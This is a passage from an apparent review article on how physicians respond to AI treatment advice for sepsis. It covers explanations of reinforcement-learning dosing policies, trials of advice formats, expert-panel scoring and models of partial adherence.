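*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a possible remedy in a later trial. 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and the advice again contained errors in three cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each answer, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

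A comparable warning for sepsis doses would be harder to build. Several policies trained on the same hospital records could recommend the same unsafe dose because they would all lack the same information, such as the result of a leg raise.

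## Do explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad?

Another proposed safeguard is to show the doctor an explanation of why the model recommended a dose. As Nagendran and colleagues describe it in their eye-tracking study, the explanation is supposed to help a doctor reject unsafe advice, either because the doctor notices a flaw in the explanation or because nothing in it justifies the dose. In the mock ward, for example, a doctor might have seen that the model used blood pressure and lactate but not the patient's leaking heart valves, and refused to raise her noradrenaline.

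In three experiments, researchers added explanations to sepsis dosing advice, and none produced clear evidence that the explanations helped clinicians spot bad advice. But none was a strong test, because two did not classify the advice as good or bad, and the third used the same explanations for safe and unsafe doses.

### What the explanations show

Between them, the experiments used five kinds of explanation. For the invented woman with pneumonia in state 412, they might look like this:

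| Explanation | What the doctor might see | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Mean arterial pressure, heart rate, lactate, urine output, age | All three experiments |
| Q-value gap | A sentence stating that the recommended doses are slightly better than the next best option | Mock ward |
| Predicted mortality | Short-term risk of death: 27% at the present noradrenaline dose, 24% at the recommended dose | Mock ward |
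| Influential training examples | Three past patients whose records did most to shape the Q-values | Mock ward |
| Ranked alternatives | Five treatments in order of Q-value, coloured by how often doctors chose each | Think-aloud study |

In both experiments that used a trained policy, the feature list explained only how the AI Clinician assigned the patient to a state, not why it recommended the dose for that state.

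For the 86-doctor experiment, Nagendran and colleagues measured how far each of the patient's readings was from the average for the state and listed the five closest, so doctors saw only where the patient resembled the group. If the woman's heart rate is 115 and the average in state 412 is 114, heart rate goes near the top. If her platelet count is far below the average, it stays off the list, even though it is a reason to doubt that she belongs in that state.

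In the 2023 think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 states to predict whether a patient belonged to it. They then used SHAP, a standard method that takes the difference between a classifier's output for one patient and its average output, and divides that difference among the patient's readings. Clinicians saw a chart of the five readings that contributed most.

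Neither list depends on the recommended dose. If a programming error made the policy recommend 0.75 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline in state 412 instead of 0.14, the woman would still belong to state 412 for the same reasons, and her doctor would see the same five features.

The Q-value gap does concern the dose, but it comes from the same estimates as the recommendation. Ji and colleagues' rebuilt AI Clinician ranked the unusual treatment above the most common one because all six patients who received it survived. If the Q-values followed the survival rates, the two treatments would score about 100 and 84. A doctor might take this large gap as strong support for the advice, despite the small sample.

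A predicted fall in mortality may also reflect which patients got which treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 systematic review of models for intensive-care sepsis, warns that a variable such as vasopressor dose may indicate how ill patients are, and that a variable's importance in a model does not show that it causes the outcome.

Influential training examples let doctors check whether past patients resemble their own. But three patients can't show how often a treatment succeeds, and the three in Ji and colleagues' example might all have been survivors.

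The ranked chart had the best chance of exposing that kind of error, because its colours would have marked the unusual treatment as one that doctors rarely chose. But a rarely chosen treatment may still be the better one.

### Dose changes with and without an explanation

In the 86-doctor experiment, explained advice shifted fluid doses by 85 ml/h on average, and unexplained advice shifted them by 90 ml/h. Both kinds shifted vasopressor doses by 0.05 mcg/kg/min. Explaining the advice with a list of features evidently did not make it more persuasive.

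These averages can't show whether the list helped doctors tell good advice from bad. A useful explanation should make doctors follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, and these two effects could cancel out in the average. Suppose half of the recommendations were good, half were bad, and plain advice shifted doses by 90 ml/h in both cases. If the explanation raised the shift to 120 ml/h for good advice and lowered it to 50 ml/h for bad advice, the average would be 85 ml/h, as in the experiment. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the design could not rule it out.

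Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations had no effect. The recommended doses alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the list of features may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Doctors making many demanding decisions in a row may have formed an early habit of using or ignoring the explanation. Several doctors said afterwards that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

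That last complaint raises a problem for any explanation of this kind of system. Machine learning is appealing partly because it might find patterns that doctors miss, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern may well look implausible. Doctors who judge advice by the plausibility of its explanation would reject some of the most valuable recommendations and accept errors that come with familiar reasons. In this experiment, the implausible features also weren't the actual reasons for the dose.

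Experiments in other fields test this more directly, because the researchers knew which advice was good, but the results are not encouraging. In the school-grades experiment by Shafti and colleagues, advice influenced participants more when it came with an explanation, but good explanations added no more influence than poor ones. Simply having an explanation may have reassured participants. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by deliberately wrong recommendations.

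Nagendran and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Gaube and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors who were not imaging specialists more accurate at reading chest X-rays. The advice in that study was correct, so the result shows that explanations can help people use good advice, but not that they help people reject bad advice. X-rays may also be an easier case, because a doctor can compare the explanation with the image but has nothing at the bedside to compare with a Q-value gap.

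### Higher ratings, similar decisions

On seven-point scales, clinicians in the think-aloud study rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with text alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not change significantly, and they matched the advice about equally often with either display.

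The chart may not fully explain the higher ratings, because the displays always came in the same order and clinicians may have come to like the system more as they got used to it. Sivaraman and colleagues also had too few decisions to detect a modest change in concordance.

Some clinicians tried to read the chart as a justification for the dose. One had assumed that a recommendation rested on central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) and was surprised to see blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, instead. This clinician said the chart "makes you try and guess where the recommendations are coming from". Another asked why a low blood urea nitrogen would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, found no answer, and went against the advice. But the model had used the low reading only to help place the patient in a group, not to choose the treatment.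 The clinician may have been right to reject the advice, but did so because of a misreading of the chart.

Seeing the ranked alternatives sometimes changed clinicians' decisions. One clinician dropped a plan to restart vasopressors partly because "very few people would have gone back on pressors". Another took a high score to mean better outcomes and concluded, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." Neither seems to have used the chart to check the advice for mistakes. Three others worried that showing what most doctors do would steer novices towards common errors.

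Clinicians also rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with ranked alternatives than with no AI. They always worked without AI first and saw this display last, so tiredness may have contributed. The extra difficulty isn't necessarily bad, since Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a dense display may prompt doctors to consider options they had neglected. But in their 2026 experiment with 228 physicians, they found no clear sign that those who saw two or three options followed good ones more readily than poor ones. One physician called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

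### Where doctors looked

In the mock ward, each recommendation, safe or unsafe, came with four explanations on the same large screen. For the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, the researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on something.

| Average fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 | +37% |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 | +25% |

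Doctors looked at the AI screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues attributed almost all of the extra attention to the recommended doses and concluded that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" doctors from unsafe advice.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that when the advice was unsafe, doctors may have made anywhere from about four fewer fixations on the explanations to 42 more, on a base of 75.

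A bigger problem is that each patient had the same four explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. For the woman with infected heart valves, the same reasons accompanied noradrenaline doses of 0.02 and 0.47 mcg/kg/min. A careful reader might have noticed that the reasons did not fit the larger dose, but the explanations contained nothing that could distinguish good advice from bad. The researchers kept them the same to avoid adding another variable. They note that a fuller design would have combined safe and unsafe advice with good, poor and absent explanations, making six conditions.

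The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it also can't show whether they raised or lowered the 83% rate at which doctors stopped unsafe doses. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that explanations could add little.

Looking at an explanation is also different from using it. A doctor may take in a simple graph at a glance, or read a paragraph twice without understanding it. The training examples attracted the most attention for their size, and the feature list the least. But the examples were mostly text and the feature list was mostly graphical, so reading time could account for the difference. Doctors blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output as when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. People usually blink less when concentrating, so doctors may have studied the AI's output less closely than the number of fixations suggests.

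With these limits, the study supports a narrower conclusion. Doctors did not obviously turn to the explanations when a dose alarmed them.

### Ratings are a poor guide to behaviour

Many studies of explanations rely on questionnaires, but in the sepsis experiments doctors' ratings did not predict what they did. In the 86-doctor experiment, trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not choose doses closer to the explained advice. In the mock ward, doctors rated the explanations higher, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at it. They rated the training examples at 1.4, although these drew the most attention relative to their size.

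Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was could be accurate even if they show no overall link with adherence. An explanation might help one doctor reject a bad dose and another accept a good one. Both would rightly call it useful, but only the second would prescribe close to the recommended dose. To find out whether ratings predict better decisions, researchers would need to know which advice was good.

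In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will soon die or need intensive care. An attribution explanation scored each reading by how much it contributed to the predicted risk. A counterfactual explanation showed which readings would have to change for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold. A rule-based explanation listed conditions, such as a lactate above 1.4, that were enough to keep the patient above that threshold.

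All three types of explanation increased clinicians' stated trust and understanding, with attribution explanations increasing them most. But the model flagged all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. Clinicians never saw a wrong prediction, so the study can't show whether the explanations would also have made them trust errors more.

Besides collecting ratings, Brown and colleagues asked clinicians to rank the five most important readings before and after each explanation. Attribution explanations changed these rankings most. This may be because they displayed five to seven readings, enough to fill a top five, while the other two types averaged fewer than four.

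Reviews of the wider field suggest that there is less evidence on clinicians' behaviour than on their attitudes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 28 of 57 studies reported increases in clinicians' stated trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and 11 reported positive changes in observed behaviour. These counts don't show how often trust fails to change behaviour, because many studies may have measured only one of the two. In the review of sepsis models, 64 studies reported some form of explanation, but few showed how it would change what clinicians do.

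### Explanations built for reinforcement learning

The feature lists in these experiments came from methods designed for models that make a single prediction. A reinforcement-learning policy chooses each action partly for what it makes possible later, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of the technique in healthcare, argues that methods such as SHAP have a limited ability to capture these longer-term reasons. For example, a policy might recommend a modest dose of fluid now only because its calculations assume that fluid will be removed tomorrow. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues decided against explanations designed for reinforcement learning because these generally require either a different training method or an accurate model of how patients change over time.

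Since then, researchers have developed methods that explain the choice of treatment more directly, but they have mostly not tested them on clinicians. A counterfactual explanation, for example, shows how a patient's situation would have to differ for the policy to choose another treatment. It could reveal that a patient is so near the boundary between two of the AI Clinician's states that a trivial change in one reading would lead to a very different recommended dose. A doctor who saw this would have good reason to doubt the dose.

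*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that such explanations have improved people's understanding of a program's behaviour in controlled studies, but have been used only in simple settings such as Atari games. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for finding small changes to a series of insulin doses that would have controlled a patient's blood sugar better. The evaluation used a diabetes simulator and a lunar-landing game.

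Other developers use language models to write a rationale for each recommendation. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes one such system and evaluates it on two hospital datasets. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the system writes the rationale after choosing the treatment, and the developers did not evaluate how clinicians would use it. A rationale written afterwards can't have been the reason for the choice. It may still mention facts worth checking, but a fluent argument could also make a bad dose look reasonable.

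Explanations may be more useful to developers than to doctors, because developers have time to examine a policy before any doctor sees its advice. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) used explanation methods to audit a sepsis policy and found that it relied mainly on past doses instead of the patient's changing condition. A doctor looking at one recommendation at a time would struggle to notice that pattern.

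The most promising result among clinicians comes from *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, though its program doesn't use reinforcement learning. Sivaraman and colleagues showed some of the fellows two lists of a patient's features, one of those typical of similar patients and one of those that were unusual. They saw no sign that the typical features influenced anyone. But one patient's unusual features included a history of heart-valve disease, which conflicted with a recent scan. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked for more evidence and decided that her heart could tolerate more fluid.

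This suggests that the feature list in the 86-doctor experiment, which showed only where a patient was typical, may have left out the most useful information. The result is tentative because only five fellows saw the cue and nobody knows whether the extra fluid would have helped. The unusual features also led the fellows to re-examine the patient rather than find fault with a recommendation.

Another fellow in the same study was surprised by a prediction that a patient would do best if both fluids and vasopressors were stopped. The fellow soon thought of a possible reason, that the sedative propofol was lowering her blood pressure, and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if she improved. The program had not suggested the sedative as a cause. The fellow may have been right, but an experienced doctor could probably think of an equally plausible reason for a wrong prediction.

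## Do doctors decide better with imperfect advice than without it?

Doctors can respond to advice without treating patients any better. Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether a program's advice improved decisions in a 2026 experiment. They asked 228 American critical-care physicians to treat difficult sepsis cases with and without the advice, and scored each choice against the ratings of five experts. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made a top-rated choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two other ways of presenting the advice did no better than giving none.

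### Good on average, weaker on hard cases

The program ranks treatments by the death rates of similar past patients and does not use RL. Its advice looks much like an RL policy's, so the experiment is better evidence about how doctors use such advice than about how good an RL policy's advice would be.

The researchers first used weighted importance sampling to test the program on 6,928 patients whose records it had not learned from. Survival counted +15 and death −15, with small adjustments as organ function improved or worsened. They estimated that the program's policy would score 2.97 points higher than the treatments doctors had given (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

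Survival scores 30 points more than death, so a gain of 2.97 points would mean roughly 10 more survivors per 100 patients. That would be surprising, because the Australasian trial of 1,000 patients found no difference in days alive and out of hospital between two quite different strategies. Some of the estimated gain may come from differences between the patients who got each treatment.

The average also masked a weakness, which the researchers found when they repeated the calculation for patients who met various definitions of a severe or complex case in at least a fifth of their 4-hour steps.

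| Patients | Number | Program's value minus doctors' value (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
| Very different treatments plausible | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Many treatments plausible | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |

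In the last three rows the estimates favour the doctors, but all three intervals include zero, so the program may have been no worse. There is better evidence that the program's advantage shrank. Compared with all other patients, the drop was significant for those with many abnormal results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Severe illness alone made almost no difference.

The program also disagreed with doctors more often in complex cases. Its vasopressor choice matched theirs 90.5% of the time overall, but 74.6% when it found many plausible treatments. A hospital that saw only the overall estimate might expect the program to help most with difficult patients, even though it could help least with them.

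### Three ways to present the advice

Of the 1,691 physicians on the researchers' recruitment lists, 247 took part and 228 finished. More than three-quarters rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. They took a median of 106 seconds per case.

All six cases described real MIMIC-IV patients with invented names, chosen because they were complex. Richard Sullivan, for example, is a 71-year-old with heart failure who went into septic shock from an infected gallbladder. He is on a ventilator and two vasopressors, he has received three litres of fluid in a day, and his lungs are getting worse. A doctor might give a diuretic to remove fluid, wean him off one vasopressor, or change nothing for now.

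Physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Twelve were the combinations of fluid and vasopressor on the treatment grid. The others were conditional, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The program ranked only the 12 combinations, so it could not recommend a conditional plan.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. One group saw a single recommended treatment, the one with the lowest estimated death rate. Another saw two or three treatments with low estimated death rates, labelled as options to consider. The last group saw one to three treatments with the highest estimated death rates, labelled as options to avoid. Each physician also worked through one randomly chosen case without advice, an improvement on the 2023 think-aloud study, in which the unaided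 case always came first.

Some RL methods could provide advice in the less prescriptive formats. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a policy to offer a set of treatments with similar expected rewards, so that a doctor could choose among them based on factors such as side effects. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) describes a method that flags treatments likely to lead to a state from which a bad outcome is inevitable.

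Sivaraman and colleagues expected these formats to protect doctors from bad advice. A list of several treatments is more likely to include a good one, and it leaves the final choice to the doctor.

### No clear gain over unaided decisions

The researchers called a choice optimal if the expert panel scored no other plan for that patient higher. They also estimated how often physicians would have chosen optimally if they had always followed the advice.

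| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it did significantly better than showing options to avoid.

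The result doesn't rule out a benefit either. The researchers planned to include enough physicians to detect an odds ratio of 1.8, and the observed ratio was slightly lower, at 1.69. If the nine-point gap is real, the single recommendation would produce about one extra optimal choice in every 11 decisions.

However, the researchers had pre-registered (published in advance) a plan to use the panel's full seven-point scores. They changed the main measure to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret, and reported the original analysis in a supplement. In that analysis, the single recommendation's advantage over no advice was smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67), and its advantage over options to avoid was barely significant (p = 0.049).

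In one supplementary analysis, doctors made more "good enough" choices with the single recommendation than with no advice, after adjusting for the quality of the advice (p = 0.008). The difference was not significant without the adjustment, so this is weak support for a benefit.

Physicians who saw the single recommendation did about 24 percentage points better than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it, a gap that Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise. Unaided physicians also beat that figure, by 15 points, so only the remaining nine points could come from using the advice well, and they may be due to chance.

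In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians would have scored 0.667 by always following the advice, but they scored about 0.36 with or without it. In the sepsis experiment, poor advice did not clearly lower physicians' performance. In both cases, testing the advice alone would have poorly predicted how clinicians performed with it.

### Advice adaptation

Exact matches with a single recommendation rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. The rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so there is little sign that physicians could tell which plans to copy.

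Other physicians moved to a neighbouring plan on the treatment grid, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". Physicians often accepted the advice about fluid but changed the vasopressor part. For Margaret Kim, a 63-year-old with a kidney infection, the share of physicians who made a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid rose by 24 percentage points. The program could not have suggested that plan, but its advice seems to have led physicians to it.

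Physicians' use of neighbouring plans did depend on the quality of the advice:

| Chose a neighbouring plan | Without advice | With one recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| When the recommendation was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| When the recommendation was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The rise after poor advice was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was significant. After poor advice, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians selectively improved weak recommendations, probably because surprising advice made them reconsider the case.

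There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern. Unaided physicians tended to start further from poor advice than from good advice. Suppose that 40% of physicians who disagree with a recommendation move one step towards it, whatever its quality, and that everyone beyond the neighbouring plans starts two steps away. With invented starting positions for 100 physicians, the result would be:

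| | Recommended plan | Neighbouring plan | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice: before | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Good advice: after | 34 | 48 | 18 |
| Poor advice: before | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| Poor advice: after | 15 | 43 | 42 |

In this example, physicians who start near the recommended plan move all the way to it, and those who start further away move only partway. Choices close to the plan therefore become less common after good advice and more common after poor advice, even though nobody has judged the advice. The real fall after good advice was larger than in the example, so this mechanism may not fully explain the results.

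The evidence also comes from only six patients. Judging by the percentages, the single recommendation was good for two of them and poor for four. Doctors who moved partway towards the poor advice made better decisions because the best plans for those patients were often next to the recommended one. If a program's mistakes were further from the best plan, the same behaviour could make decisions worse.

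Limited direct evidence suggests that advice made physicians think again. Seven of the 158 who left comments wrote that it had prompted them to think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians who saw the single recommendation were also more likely to report second-guessing their plan.

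### Why lists did not help

An earlier trial had suggested that a list of suggestions might influence doctors more than a single suggestion would. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 physicians two cases of chronic pain, each with an existing treatment plan. Physicians switched to an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one, and in 62% when they saw at least two. But the researchers had chosen anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits, so physicians had little chance of choosing a bad one.

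The sepsis program's lists were less reliable, good for three patients and poor for the other three. When the list was poor, physicians who saw it chose a listed plan 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. Good lists also raised this rate, from 29.7% to 57.2%, which may be why overall quality did not fall.

Warnings had less room to help because unaided physicians chose the treatments the program warned against only about 10% of the time. For three patients, the program warned against a highly rated treatment. Physicians' use of the treatments it warned against for these patients fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so some physicians probably gave up a good plan. Twenty-three physicians commented that being told what not to do was less helpful than being told what to do.

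When an RL policy offers several treatments, its value depends on how doctors use the list. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) proposes estimating that value with a "choice function", a mathematical model of how a clinician chooses from the list. In the sepsis experiment, physicians chose a listed option in only 38.5% of decisions, so a choice function that assumed they always did would have been wrong most of the time.

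### Can a panel recognise advice better than its own?

All of these results depend on the expert panel. Its five members, who had 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience, scored 88 plans from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). They discussed the 28 plans on which their scores differed by more than three points and agreed on a score for each. The researchers used the median score for the rest. For some patients the highest score was only 5, so the experts did not always feel sure about an "optimal" treatment.

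A panel can't give credit for knowledge it doesn't have. If a program correctly found that patients like Richard do better when doctors stop both vasopressors early, but the experts thought this was dangerous, physicians who followed the advice would get low scores, and this scoring would penalise the program most heavily where its advice was better than the experts' judgement.

Experts also disagree with each other. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) analysed the severity ratings that 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow gave to the same 60 sets of patient readings. Agreement was only fair, at 0.383 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained on the majority's ratings were consistently suboptimal. Choosing a treatment is arguably harder than rating severity, so another five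 experts might have selected different optimal plans.

Sivaraman and colleagues defend the panel's scores as the best clinical knowledge available and note that other studies of doctors and AI use the same approach. Patients' outcomes, the obvious alternative, are hard to tie to any one decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate medical AI, found that only 16 of the 4,609 benchmarks it counted were reusable treatment benchmarks that involve real outcomes.

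The defence is reasonable for this program because the analysis of past patients, which used deaths instead of opinions, also suggested that the program was weaker in complex cases. Two flawed measures that agree are more convincing than either alone, although the analysis of deaths did not establish that the program was worse than doctors.

The panel would be a poorer judge of a policy that might outperform specialists. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI advice for cancer teams, warns that neither agreement nor disagreement with a panel of doctors proves whether advice is correct.

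### Which information changed doctors' thinking?

Scores can't show which part of a display influenced a decision. Sivaraman and colleagues investigated this in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, using the same kind of nearest-neighbour program. They use "reasoning cue" to mean any single piece of information from an AI that could affect a decision, such as a risk score or the mention of a treatment.

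The researchers first followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed some of the clinicians. Opinions on how much fluid to give varied widely. One clinician called a specialised unit "an evidence-free zone". Clinicians saw a use for AI in decisions such as how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatment from a recovering patient.

The researchers then asked 25 fellows to think aloud while treating four patients. Each fellow treated one patient without AI and saw a different display for each of the other three. The study used seven displays, which combined eight types of cue. The researchers told the fellows that expert clinicians had validated the model and that its information was generally accurate, which may have made them more receptive than the doctors in the mock ward.

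| What fellows saw | How it affected their thinking |
|---|---|
| A treatment mentioned | Some considered an option they might have missed |
| Few past doctors had chosen their plan | Some doubted the plan or dropped it |
| Most past doctors had made the same choice | Some felt reassured, or chose it over another plausible plan |
| A moderate risk of needing a vasopressor | Some tried a little fluid to see how the patient responded |
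| Lower predicted risk with one plan | Some used it to choose between plans they already had in mind |
| No clear difference in risk between plans | Some felt free to follow their usual practice |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Some looked again at conflicting evidence |
| Features typical of similar patients | No visible effect |

Richard's case is the clearest example of how mentioning a treatment affects whether doctors consider it. Every display for him mentioned diuretics in some way, and 12 of the 19 fellows who saw one considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. One fellow said they "wouldn't necessarily have thought about" diuretics unless Richard's breathing had got worse.

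With so few fellows, chance alone could produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, and the researchers noticed the pattern while looking through many others. The study also did not establish whether diuretics were the right choice. The doctors who originally treated Richard gave no fluid and continued his vasopressors. Still, the result fits the larger experiment, in which listing a treatment made physicians more likely to choose it.

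Fellows also abandoned a plan in four cases after learning that few doctors had chosen it. One wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to treat the excess fluid. In the 86-doctor experiment in London, by contrast, a plot of past doctors' doses had no significant effect. The new displays may have had more influence because they showed fellows directly that their own plan was rare. But a rare plan can be a good one, so this information could also lead doctors to abandon good decisions.

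A finding of "no difference" can also mislead. One fellow who saw no clear difference in risk between vasopressor plans concluded that "you could have done anything here". But the program compared only 100 similar patients. If 10 of 50 patients died after one treatment and 15 of 50 after another, the sample would be too small for the difference to be statistically significant, even though a true gap of 10 percentage points would matter a great deal.

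### One recommendation or several cues?

The two studies seem to support different designs. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* argues for moving beyond recommendations and giving doctors information that supports their own reasoning. In the larger experiment, the most direct format had the best results, and the less prescriptive formats did not help.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The two less prescriptive formats in the experiment still named treatments, and the think-aloud study suggests that naming a treatment is enough to make doctors consider it. If so, a list of three options may draw doctors towards the bad ones as well as the good. The experiment did not test showing doctors unusual features or the choices of past doctors, which name a preferred treatment less directly or not at all.

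The studies also measured different things. The fellows' comments showed which information changed their reasoning, but nobody scored the quality of their decisions. When the unusual-features cue led some fellows to give more fluid to the patient with a history of heart-valve disease, Sivaraman and colleagues called this a "bolder decision", which is not necessarily a better one. The studies are also not fully independent, because four of the experiment's six patients had already appeared in the think-aloud study.

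After the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues suggested showing doctors the most direct advice first and letting them open further options. They also proposed marking cases that the program detects as complex, so that doctors know when its advice is less reliable. The first idea fits the comments of eight physicians who complained that the AI added to their burden, none of whom had seen the single recommendation. The second fits the analysis of past patients, but neither study tested such a warning.

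Timing may matter as much as format. Several fellows wanted to form their own impression before looking at a patient's unusual features, and one said the cue would be most useful on a "second pass" if the patient was not improving. Two physicians in the experiment also wanted to make an initial decision before seeing the options to avoid. A display could therefore show an unusual feature or a single alternative only after the doctor has a plan. Another experiment with scored decisions would be needed to test whether this works better than showing one recommendation from the start.

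## What happens to a learned policy's benefit when doctors follow only part of it?

Researchers usually evaluate a learned policy by reweighting old records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed it. When Tang and colleagues did this for sepsis, they assumed, as the AI Clinician's developers had, that doctors would give a recommended treatment 99% of the time. Under this assumption, the best policy scored about 92 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 73 for the treatments doctors had given.

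Doctors in the experiments followed advice far less often, and sometimes only in part. Patients would get a mix of the policy's treatments and their doctors' own. Following a third of the advice might produce a third of the 19-point gain, but it might also produce no gain or leave patients worse off than before.

### A blend of two policies

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the blend with one equation:

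π_eff = θ × π_alg + (1 − θ) × π_base

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is what doctors do without advice, and π_eff is the treatment patients receive. The adherence level, θ, is the share of decisions in which doctors follow the recommendation. In the rest, they do what they would have done without advice. Suppose doctors give patients in a certain state a vasopressor 20% of the time, and the policy always recommends one. If θ is 0.4, these patients get a vasopressor 52% of the time (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 20%).

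A single value of θ is too simple for intensive care. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that doctors may disregard advice more often when a patient is critically ill and follow it more readily when it is close to their usual practice. They therefore let θ depend on the patient's state *s* and the recommended action *a*. The patient gets treatment *a* with probability θ(s, a) and the usual treatment otherwise. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) makes a similar change for hepatitis C drugs by predicting how well patients will adhere to each treatment instead of assuming that they take every dose.

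A policy's benefit can depend heavily on which patients doctors follow it for. Suppose the advice is worth 1 point for each of 80 stable patients and 10 points for each of 20 unstable ones, or 280 points if doctors always follow it. They follow it for 60% of the stable patients and 20% of the unstable ones, which is 52% overall. Multiplying 280 by 52% gives an expected benefit of about 146 points, but the actual benefit is 88 because doctors follow the advice least often for the patients it would help most.

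### When a compromise is worse than either plan

In the equation, doctors either accept a whole recommendation or reject it, but half of the clinicians in the think-aloud study accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others. Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient only fluid (value 70), and the system recommends only a vasopressor (value 74). If the doctor adds the vasopressor but still gives the fluid, the value is only 60, perhaps because the patient's weak heart cannot handle extra fluid while the drug makes it pump against more resistance.

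If usual care has a value of 70 and the recommended treatment has a value of 74, doctors who follow the recommendation half the time and ignore it the other half get an average of 72. But if half of the doctors add the recommended vasopressor and keep their own choice of fluid, while the other half ignore the advice, the average is 65, five points below usual care.

Combining the treatments could also be better than either alone. In the 2026 experiment with 228 physicians, those who moved partway towards poor advice often reached a better plan. To know whether a compromise helps, developers must estimate the value of the compromise itself, which they can do only if enough doctors have tried it before.

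### Why the best policy may be the wrong one to recommend

Following only some of a policy's recommendations can harm patients, even when doctors follow each accepted recommendation in full. For example, a policy might restrict a patient's fluid at noon because it will recommend a vasopressor at four o'clock. A doctor who accepts the restriction but later refuses the vasopressor leaves the patient with too little of either treatment.

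Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a small example with this structure. Usual care leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The policy takes a different route, through a situation that doctors are not used to, and collects a bonus of 0.1 on the way to the same reward. However, a doctor who reverts to habit in the unfamiliar situation ends up with −1 at every later step. With each reward worth half as much as it would have been one step earlier, their formula gives these totals:

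| Share of recommendations followed | Total value |
|---|---|
| 0% (usual care) | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
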